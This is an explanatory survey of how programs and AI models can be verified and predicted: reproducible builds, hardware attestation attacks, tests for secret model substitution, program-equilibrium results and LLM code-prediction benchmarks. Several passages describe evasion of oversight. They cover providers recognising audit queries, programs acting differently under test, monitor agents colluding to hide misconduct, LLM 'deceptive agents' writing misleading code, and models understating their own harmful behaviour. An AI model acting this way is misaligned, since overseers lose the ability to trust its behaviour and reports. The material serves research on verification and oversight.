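A build is reproducible if the same source code, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same binary. Anyone can then compile the source and compare the result with the distributed binary. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes the practice, says the aim is to let several third parties agree on whether someone compromised a build. Ordinary builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date recorded in the file.

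The Linux distribution Debian shows that the practice can work on a large scale. According to statistics from Reproducible Builds, 96.3% of the 37,679 source packages in one version of Debian's next release are reproducible. *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reports that since 9 May 2026 Debian has blocked packages that fail the check from entering that release.

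But if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary. David A. Wheeler's countermeasure is to compile the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile that source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. A mismatch reveals tampering if compilation is reproducible and the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

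A reproducible build links source code to a binary but gives no evidence about which binary a distant machine is running. Some processors can provide that evidence through remote attestation. They run a program in a protected area, calculate a short fingerprint of its initial code and data, and sign the fingerprint with a secret key held in the hardware. The predictor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. This requires trusting the chip maker. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces the reports from one of Intel's systems back to software and certificates that Intel supplies. The fingerprint also covers only the program's starting state, so the predictor still has to forecast the inputs that arrive later.

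The two checks are most useful together, because someone who has read only the source code can't tell from a binary's fingerprint alone whether the binary came from that code. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to match fingerprints to source code for 115 applications that use protected hardware. For 88 of them, the developers hadn't published both the source code and a reference fingerprint or binary. Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the fingerprint for only ten of the other 27, and three of those required unpublished information from the developers. So 91% of the applications could produce a signed report that an outsider couldn't trace to source code. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they didn't prioritise or even consider reproducibility.

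For a remote language model that comes with no signed report, a tester can still examine the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The tester needs a copy of the advertised model, which gives a probability for each token in an answer. Let *s*ₜ be how surprising token *t* is (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and *V* the total expected variance. The answer's score is

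*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ)/√*V*.

An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, while one from another model may score much higher. Honest providers also change the scores, for example by making word choice more or less random, but such settings tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore adjusts for a common shift, counts the answers that still score above 3, and compares that count with the counts honest settings produce.

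With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, the test never detected it at 10% of requests and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also evade tests that use unusual questions by recognising the questions and sending them to the genuine model.

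| Check | What it can establish | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This binary comes from this source code | The compiler and the people who rebuild the program |
| Signed hardware report | This binary started on a genuine protected machine | The chip maker, its hardware and the secrecy of the signing key |
| Statistical test | Past answers resemble the advertised model's | The tester's copy of the model, and the provider's failure to recognise the test |

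### Recent failures of signed reports

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware checks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes how researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. They had physical access to the machines and used equipment costing less than $1,000. The keys also undermined the signed reports for Nvidia's AI chips, so a program could appear to be protected when it wasn't.

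Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Intel's protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a response to a related attack, said that AMD planned no fix. This position may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff, but it is much less reassuring for a predictor, since the agent's owner may have both physical access to the machine and a reason to tamper with it.

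Some attacks need no physical access. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) reported that a malicious server operator could forge the signed report from certain AMD systems. It adds that the attack requires deep control of the server and that AMD has listed a fix dated August.

A genuine report can also mislead if it comes from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that are supposed to end at a verified machine. The researchers showed that a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

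A correct result can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues note that a service that passes their tests today may change its model tomorrow. A predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box before the agent chooses, so it needs evidence about the program that will make the real choice.

### Why a small share of tampering grows

Suppose a provider replaces the advertised model in 5% of its answers. If it chooses the 5% at random, a forecast based on the advertised model is still right at least 95% of the time, which is more than enough in both problems. But the provider could make the replacement only when the choice is worth money, and the forecast could then be wrong in every such case, even though the overall replacement rate is still 5%.

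The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the incentive works. Let *s* be the share of disguised defectors among players whose code looks cooperative. A conditional cooperator, which cooperates with everyone in this group, gets 2 from a genuine cooperator and −1 from a disguised defector. Its expected payoff is

2(1 − *s*) − *s* = 2 − 3*s*.

A disguised defector gets 3 from a conditional cooperator and 0 from another disguised defector, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 3*s*.

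| Disguised defectors | Conditional cooperator | Disguised defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.97 | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the share stayed at 1%, disguised defectors would lower a conditional cooperator's average payoff by only 0.03 per game. Cooperation would remain better than open defection, which yields 0, until the share reached two thirds. But disguise yields exactly 1 more than honest cooperation at every value of *s*, so players always have a reason to switch to it.

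Evolutionary game theory offers a simple model of the growth, called replicator dynamics. The share of each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. The average here is 2(1 − *s*), which disguised defectors exceed by 1 − *s*, so

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*).

The share grows from 1% to 50% in about 4.6 units of time and reaches 99% after another 4.6, while the average payoff falls towards 0. A 1% fault rate doesn't grow this way, because faults don't spread by being profitable.

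Checks can reverse the growth in disguised defectors without catching all of them. Suppose a check exposes a disguised defector with probability *d* and never accuses an honest player, and conditional cooperators defect against anyone it exposes. While disguised defectors are rare, their average payoff is about 3(1 − *d*), compared with 2 for honest players, so their share shrinks if *d* is above 1/3. This matches the break-even accuracy of 2/3, because a check that is right about all the honest cooperators and a third of the disguised defectors has an average accuracy of 2/3 across the two groups.

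The more common disguised defectors already are, the more conditional cooperators lose to them, and the better the check has to be to drive them out. Their share *s* shrinks only while it is below (3*d* − 1)/(2*d*), where *d* is the fraction of them that the check catches. A check that catches half of them can drive them out if their share is 40%, but not if it is 60%.

In Newcomb's problem, a much weaker check is enough to deter tampering. Suppose the predictor detects a switched program with probability *d* and leaves the opaque box empty whenever it does. An owner who switches programs then expects $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *d*, compared with $1,000,000 for running an honest one-boxer. Tampering is therefore unprofitable if the detection rate is above 1 in 1,000.

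These calculations treat *d* as fixed, but the tamperer can study the check and choose the disguise it is least likely to catch. A success rate measured against known substitutes may therefore overstate the rate against someone trying to avoid detection.

### Changes the opponent cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues, whose proof system settled the game between DupocBot and CupodBot, also work out in the same paper what happens when players can always avoid detection. In their model, a program receives a signal instead of its opponent's source code. The signal is a set of probabilities for the programs the opponent might have submitted. It depends on the opponent's actual program but may not identify it.

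A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program they might submit, every signal their program might receive and every action they might want, there is another program that

- gives the opponent the same signal as the original program, and
- takes the desired action when it receives that signal.

The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which each player submits one program without randomising. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the game without programs.

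The proof has two directions. For the first, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and take actions *a* and *b*.

1. Suppose another action, *x*, would give the first player more than *a* does against *b*.
2. The first player can submit a program that takes action *x* but gives the opponent the same signal as before.
3. The opponent's program has received the same input, so it still takes action *b*.
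4. The first player has gained by replacing only their own program, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

So *a* must be a best reply to *b*, and by the same argument *b* must be a best reply to *a*. Conversely, given any pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, each player can submit a program that always takes that player's equilibrium action. Neither program responds to signals, so a player who switches programs can change only their own action and gains nothing.

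In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. This holds even if only one player can deviate undetectably. Steps 1 to 4 show that this player must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating and could avoid that by submitting DefectBot, so both defect.

The theorem covers owners who can show any program and run another, because the signal then depends only on the program they show. It also applies to some tests of behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an opponent observes a program only on certain test inputs, the owner can change its behaviour on all other inputs unnoticed. Testing can therefore deter defection only if the program can't distinguish the test from the real game.

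At the other extreme, a program that sees its opponent's exact code detects every change of program, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't determine what happens when a signal reveals only some information about the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues investigated these cases by computer.

### Eight programs with a full view of each other

The experiment uses the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others decide by running the opponent against simpler programs:

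- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent's behaviour.

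Duclaux and colleagues first let every program see exactly which opponent it faced. They calculated all the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random, and found three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and each get a payoff of 2. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players then cooperate in 11 games out of 18, and each averages 1.5. In the third, both players always defect and get 0.

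DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with a probability of at least 1/9. In one such equilibrium, both players submit CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as from cooperating. If the other player submitted CooperateBot any more often, the player would gain by switching.

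Players may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even if one exists, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares of the eight programs, again using replicator dynamics. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 of them.

### Cooperation with a partial view

Duclaux and colleagues then blurred the signals. The transparency level *t* is the fraction of the uncertainty about which program the opponent is that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so

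*t* = 1 − (average uncertainty left, in bits)/3.

The signal reveals nothing at *t* = 0 and identifies the opponent at *t* = 1. At *t* = 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is 1.56 bits, about the same as with three equally likely programs.

A signal gives the most probability to the opponent's actual program and less to programs that differ more from it. To measure the difference, Duclaux and colleagues counted how many of the eight opponents the two programs treat differently for behavioural signals, and how many edits it takes to turn one program's code into the other's for syntactic signals.

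Each program also has a caution level α. It cooperates if the signal gives a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if their identity were certain. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, DupocBot cooperates only if the signal gives at least an 80% probability that its opponent provably cooperates with it. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can cooperate with a program that defects against it.

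The researchers tried 101 transparency levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and nine caution levels. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations from random starting points. For the six highest caution levels, the table gives the lowest transparency level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
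|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 is mutual defection. One step higher, at *t* = 0.48, both players can also cooperate in equilibrium, and all the simulated populations do, which raises the average payoff from 0 to 2. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every transparency level, but no simulated population ends there once full cooperation is possible.

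At a caution level of 1, no program except CooperateBot cooperates without full transparency. Any blurred signal leaves some probability on all eight programs, and each of the other seven would defect against at least one of them, so the probability that cooperation is the right response never reaches the certainty they require.

Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of behavioural signals, such as *t* = 0.34 to 0.37 at a caution level of 0.9. There the populations keep cycling between CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about 20% of games.

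Duclaux and colleagues don't see more cooperation as necessarily good, because they are interested in AI agents that check each other's work, and such agents may cooperate by hiding each other's misconduct. Limiting what these agents can learn about each other could then be a safeguard.

### What a small, fixed library cannot show

The populations can only choose among the eight programs they start with, so nobody can add a ninth that looks like DupocBot but defects, as a tamperer would want to. Behavioural signals rule out such a disguise by design, because they depend on what a program does. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing programs imprecisely, not the effect of deliberate disguise.

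Even under full transparency, adding two programs, DupocTrollBot and the similar CupodTrollBot, to the library reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DupocBot. DefectBot therefore scores 3 against it while DupocBot scores 0, which helps defectors survive. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and a related program, the share returned to 100%. A program designed to undermine cooperation might do more damage than either of these two.

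The exact thresholds also depend on giving all the programs the same caution level and treating all eight opponents as equally likely when calculating transparency. The results also depend on certain proofs about failed searches being too long for DupocBot to find, which nobody has established. If DupocBot can find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels there is no single threshold, because cooperation also appears in separate ranges of low transparency.

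The programs also make poor use of the signal they receive. At every transparency level above 0, the opponent's actual program has the highest probability in the signal. A program that assumed it faced the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly every time and could cooperate where the cautious programs defect, but none of the eight does this. Below the thresholds, cooperation therefore fails even though every change of program alters the signal and is detectable.

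## How accurately programs and language models have predicted each other from code

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a contributor to LessWrong, ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Every program played every other once.

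The payoffs were 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. With these payoffs the break-even accuracy is 3/4. A program that crashed or ran out of time received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for playing against a defector.

### Random choices and simulations in 2013

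According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected about 80% of the time and scored 39. The other two cooperated or defected with equal probability and scored 38 and 36. All three scored less than the 40 points each program would have got if all had cooperated.

Luck mattered a great deal, since three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. One commenter therefore reran the whole tournament 100 times.

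| Entry | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent and copied the result, but only if the opponent passed a further check | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran its opponent and tried to trick opponents that ran it | 34 | 34.4 |
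| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| nshepperd | Ran its opponent, but crashed if the opponent ran other programs | 25 | 26.6 |
| CooperateBot (three copies) | Always cooperated | 24–28 | 26.1 |

Accurate prediction contributed little to the scores of the two programs with the best averages. selbram's program had a further check meant to exclude opponents that didn't seriously simulate the programs they faced. He or she had expected many similar entries and much mutual cooperation, but in the original tournament the program defected every time. A commenter found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot.

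Quinn's program exploited the time limit. An opponent that ran it twice would usually need 18 seconds, time out, and get 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. This lowered the rival's score but didn't directly raise Quinn's.

Simulation also failed against random opponents, which could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Some programs ran their opponents several times to detect this, but most didn't. Running an opponent's code was also risky because, as nshepperd noticed after the tournament, that code could probably have altered the shared programming environment and changed what the program running it did.

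Searching an opponent's code for keywords worked no better. The last-placed program cooperated with opponents whose code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own source code. It also cooperated with opponents whose code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", such as DefectBot.

The scores don't show how accurately any of these programs predicted its opponents, because nobody recorded the programs' forecasts separately from their moves. But a predictor can be too elaborate for its opponents, as several entrants found when they prepared for programs that would simulate them and instead faced CooperateBots and programs that moved at random.

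### Later tournaments

Simulation did better in a 2014 tournament in which 11 programs played matches of 100 rounds and could run each other before each move. The same three programs tied for first place in 963 of 1,000 runs. All three used simulations to check whether an opponent would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

Most of the opponents were deterministic, which made the simulations reliable. The fixed number of rounds also let programs avoid endless simulation, because a program could simulate a later round, and a chain of such simulations must stop at the last round. Even so, a program that played a variant of tit for tat without simulating anything had the second-highest average score.

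In *The Darwin Game*, programs repeatedly divided a prize by naming numbers, and the more successful ones made up a growing share of the population. A program called EarlyBirdMimicBot simulated its opponent's response to every sequence of 2s and 3s it might play over the next few turns, then chose the best sequence. It came first in an unofficial run. Its author warned that such a program can fail if opponents choose at random, run slowly or contain traps for simulators. EarlyBirdMimicBot therefore simulated only opponents whose code met strict conditions, and one rival did contain a trap.

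*The Open Strategy Dictator Game* uses strategies written in a few paragraphs of ordinary language instead of programs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads two players' strategies and decides how the first would divide a sum of money with the second. One commenter objected that the best strategy might be to manipulate the model into being generous. The organisers review entries by hand and reject clear attempts to do this. Another commenter thought that using programs had proved unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse others is itself too hard to analyse.

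### Language models that read strategy programs

Language models can read a program even if no entrant has prepared them for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well they do this with a benchmark called SPARC. The benchmark contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library. The programs average 76 lines of code, and 85 of them use randomness. The model reads each program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each program to get the correct answer.

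A model might recognise a famous strategy from its name or the comments in its code, so the researchers also prepared a "masked" version without comments or meaningful class names, and an "obfuscated" version in which random strings replaced the other names too.

| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | Obfuscated code, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
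| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons by default before answering, had the highest accuracy, 88.0% on the masked programs. Step-by-step reasoning helped the weaker models most. Obfuscation lowered the better models' accuracy by only a few percentage points, so they weren't relying mainly on names. They may still have recognised the logic of strategies from their training data.

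Accuracy was significantly lower for programs that use randomness. Part of this error is unavoidable. A program that cooperates with an independent probability of 90% in each round has a 35% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds, so the best forecast, that it will defect at least once, will be wrong that often.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the 239 programs cooperate for all ten rounds, so the accuracy of always giving the same answer is unknown. If 60% do, for example, always answering "yes" would be right 60% of the time.

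This also complicates the comparison with the break-even accuracy of 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is an average of the accuracies for cooperators and defectors. In the worst case, all of o4-mini's errors on the masked programs, 12% of the total, fall in the smaller of the two groups. If that group makes up a fraction *m* of the programs, the average accuracy is

1 − 0.12/(2*m*),

which is above 2/3 if *m* is above 18%. For Newcomb's problem, it is enough that *m* is slightly above 12%. So o4-mini probably clears both thresholds on these programs.

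It might still not clear them in a real program game. The programs in the library don't react to the model's forecast and weren't written to mislead a reader. A player who could test o4-mini in advance might choose a defector from the roughly 29 programs it misjudges, and the model's forecast about that opponent would probably be wrong. Predicting how a program treats a constant cooperator is also easier than DupocBot's task. It has a definite answer that doesn't depend on the reader, whereas DupocBot has to predict how an opponent will treat DupocBot itself.

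### Predicting exact outputs

The models in SPARC are old by late 2026, and newer tests require more than a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested whether models could predict the exact output of 371 programs without running any code. Each test case had two inputs, one of which made the program run longer. In one example, the same loop ran five times with one input and 1,002 times with the other.

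The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a high level of reasoning, correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs from shorter runs and 77.0% from longer ones. With minimal reasoning, it predicted only 46.2% and 32.9%. When the models also had to give the values of several variables partway through the long run, the best accuracy was 65.5%. Longer inputs can also change other things, such as the size of the numbers, so the length of the run alone may not explain the decline.

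Guessing an exact output by chance is nearly impossible, so these accuracies understate how well a model could predict a choice between two acts. A predictor that worked out the answer in 77% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest would be right 88.5% of the time.

The models still could hardly predict some programs. On a routine that finds the minimum-cost flow through a network, the best model got six of 60 final outputs right and the others got none. If a predictor knows 10% of the time which of two options an agent will choose, and guesses at random otherwise, it is right 55% of the time. That is accurate enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but not cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

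A predictor can avoid these errors by running the program if it has enough time and computing power. Runs of one machine-learning benchmark can take up to nine hours, according to the 2026 paper *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. Its researchers trained models to work through a program's execution in words, including programs the models had written. The models then used their predictions to choose among their own solutions to programming problems, which raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5%.

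*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compares simulating code with running it. One coding model solved 47.7% of problems when it simulated the code and 56.0% when a computer ran it. However, the simulation figure covers 350 answers and the execution figure only 284, which weakens the comparison. If the missing 66 were failures, running the code would have solved only 45%.

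### Programs that language models write against each other

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the strategies as well as read them. Two copies of Kimi K2 competed over ten stages. At each stage, each copy saw the opponent's program from the previous stage and the full history of play, described a strategy in words, and then turned it into a Python program. The two new programs then played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code.

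The researchers used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that contains a red coin and a blue one. A player earns one point for taking either coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

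The instructions produced three types of agent. A payoff maximiser tried to raise its own score, a cooperative agent did so without deceiving or harming its opponent, and a deceptive agent could mislead its opponent through its code.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents, which lost only moderately to the other two. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the programs. In its classifications, deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only type that often wrote programs mainly to mislead.

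In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned to copy that rule into its own program, use it to predict the opponent's next move, and hide the calculation behind a decoy function. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but had no decoy, so any reader could have found the calculation. The prediction also depended on the opponent keeping its program from the previous stage.

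The programs analyzed each other's current code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to their opponents, but by rewriting their programs between stages. Only 9.9% of later programs showed no link to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves.

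Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

A smaller experiment tested whether independently written programs could cooperate by recognising that they were similar, which CliqueBot can't do. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs for ten matches of 20 rounds, and was told to have them compare the opponent's code with their own. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. Similarity may not be the reason, because the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat, which would produce much the same pattern. One suggested test counted the words "COOPERATE"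 and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, so a defector could pass it by adding a few comments.

### Learning agents that see each other's parameters

These agents changed their strategies by writing new programs, whereas a neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Adrian Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied learning agents that could predict each other's play. When they also anticipated each other's learning, they reliably learned to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They had more trouble in the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way.

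Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, work out when agents that see each other's parameters would learn to cooperate without anticipating each other's learning. In their simplest model, each player has one parameter, θ. Player 1 cooperates with probability

*p*₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

and player 2's probability has the same form with the parameters exchanged. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is zero, neither player responds to the other at all.

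Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. With the payoffs used here, player 1's expected payoff is 3*p*₂ − *p*₁. When both parameters are near zero, a small increase in θ₁ raises *p*₁ by a quarter of that increase and *p*₂ by γ times as much. Player 1's payoff therefore changes at the rate

3γ/4 − 1/4,

which is positive if γ is above 1/3. Above this value, two selfish players that start near zero first move towards cooperation, and below it they move towards defection. The threshold equals the ratio *r* in Lewis's formula, what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what it gains from the other's cooperation.

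Cooperation may be unstable even if players move towards it at first. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the parameters can range from −5 to 5. If both players are at 5, each gets a payoff of about 2. If one player switches to −5, it cooperates 8% of the time while its opponent still cooperates 92% of the time, and the switching player's payoff rises to about 2.7. With γ at 1.5, the same switch lowers that player's payoff to about −0.7. Todorov and colleagues give a separate test for whether full cooperation is an equilibrium.

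They also replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network and let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players whose response started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but players who started with no response to either parameter didn't reliably learn to cooperate, although the network was capable of it.

In this model, a formula makes each player's behaviour depend on the other's parameter, without either player forecasting anything. In the simplest version, the researchers choose the strength of that dependence. The model also assumes that each player sees the other's true parameters and that the game has only two players in identical positions.

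### Running a neural network and reading it

The simplest model is easy to read because it has one parameter, θ, and a higher θ always makes an agent more likely to cooperate. But even with the small neural network, Todorov and colleagues had to restrict the design so that the response to the opponent remained identifiable near the starting point.

A large language model has billions of numerical parameters, called weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on a chosen input and see what it does, as `predict` does in Newcomb's problem. But the program that runs the model consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. Nothing in the program or the weights corresponds to a line such as `return "one box"`, so a reader usually has to run the model to find out what it will choose.

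This affects which of the earlier programs could cooperate with a neural network. The ε-grounded FairBot only has to run the network and copy its answer, but DupocBot has to prove that the network will cooperate. A proof that wrote out all the arithmetic for one input would be enormous, and a shorter one would need some general fact about the weights that nobody is likely to know. With an ordinary limit on proof length, DupocBot would find no proof and defect, even if the network would have cooperated.

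Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid the difficulty by having the network submit a short program, which others can read, test and perhaps verify. They can then predict what that program will do, but not what the network will write next.

Running a network helps predict its behavior only if the predictor has the right input. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested several ways of predicting how often language models would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule. They measured the correlation between predicted and measured rates across many situations, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that the predicted rates don't track the measured ones.

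| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, from its own past record | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's account of itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
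| Running the model on newly written, similar situations | 0.14 |
| The average behaviour of other models in the same situations | 0.53 |

Running the model on similar situations predicted its behaviour poorly, because small differences between situations could change what it did. Models predicted no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and they tended to understate their own harmful behaviour. Larger models didn't do detectably better. Other models' behaviour was the best predictor, and this is the kind of statistical evidence that Neal thought any Newcomb predictor would have to use today.

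These correlations can't be compared directly with break-even accuracies. If a model almost never abandons a correct answer, a forecast of "never" will nearly always be right about individual choices, but it doesn't show which situations make the model more likely to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma or Newcomb's problem, a predictor's forecasts must differ between agents or situations when their choices differ.

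Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict themselves, using records of each model's behaviour. The training could improve a model's predictions of the particular behaviour in those records, but it also changed that behaviour, so the retrained model's predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

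## Newcomb's problem with both boxes open and a fallible predictor

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what is in the large box. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full, and otherwise leaves the large box empty.

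```
play_open(agent):
    forecast = predict(agent, "full")
    if forecast == "one box":   large = 1,000,000;   view = "full"
    else:                       large = 0;           view = "empty"
    choice = agent(view)
    if choice == "one box":     return large
    else:                       return large + 1,000
```

The predictor calls the agent on the input "full" before anything is in the box. If the forecast is right, an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one in the real game, but its program still returns an answer for that input. The LessWrong post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* makes the general point that one can ask what an agent's program returns when given a description of a situation that can't arise for the agent, even if it may be meaningless to ask what the agent would do in that situation.

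The rule has to specify what the agent sees. Suppose the predictor forecast only whether the agent will take one box. An agent could then take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty, and every forecast would be wrong. This agent is a contrary program that doesn't have to run the predictor, because the contents of the large box reveal the forecast. Under the actual rule, the predictor correctly forecasts that this agent would take both boxes if it saw the large one full, so it leaves the large one empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

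### Evidential decision theory at and near perfect accuracy

With a perfect predictor, no agent can see a full box and take both, so this combination has probability zero. That is a problem for evidential decision theory, which values an act by its expected payoff given the act and what the agent sees. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the formula for this value only for propositions with a probability above zero.

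Let *e* be the error rate, and let *t* be the probability, before the agent looks, that it would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. The agent then sees a full box and takes both with probability *te*. The payoff in that case is $1,001,000, so the value of taking both on seeing a full box is

(*te* × 1,001,000)/(*te*) = 1,001,000.

The factor *te* cancels as long as it isn't zero. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor errs only once in a trillion games. At *e* = 0 the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. Causal decision theory avoids this problem and recommends taking both boxes at every error rate, including zero.

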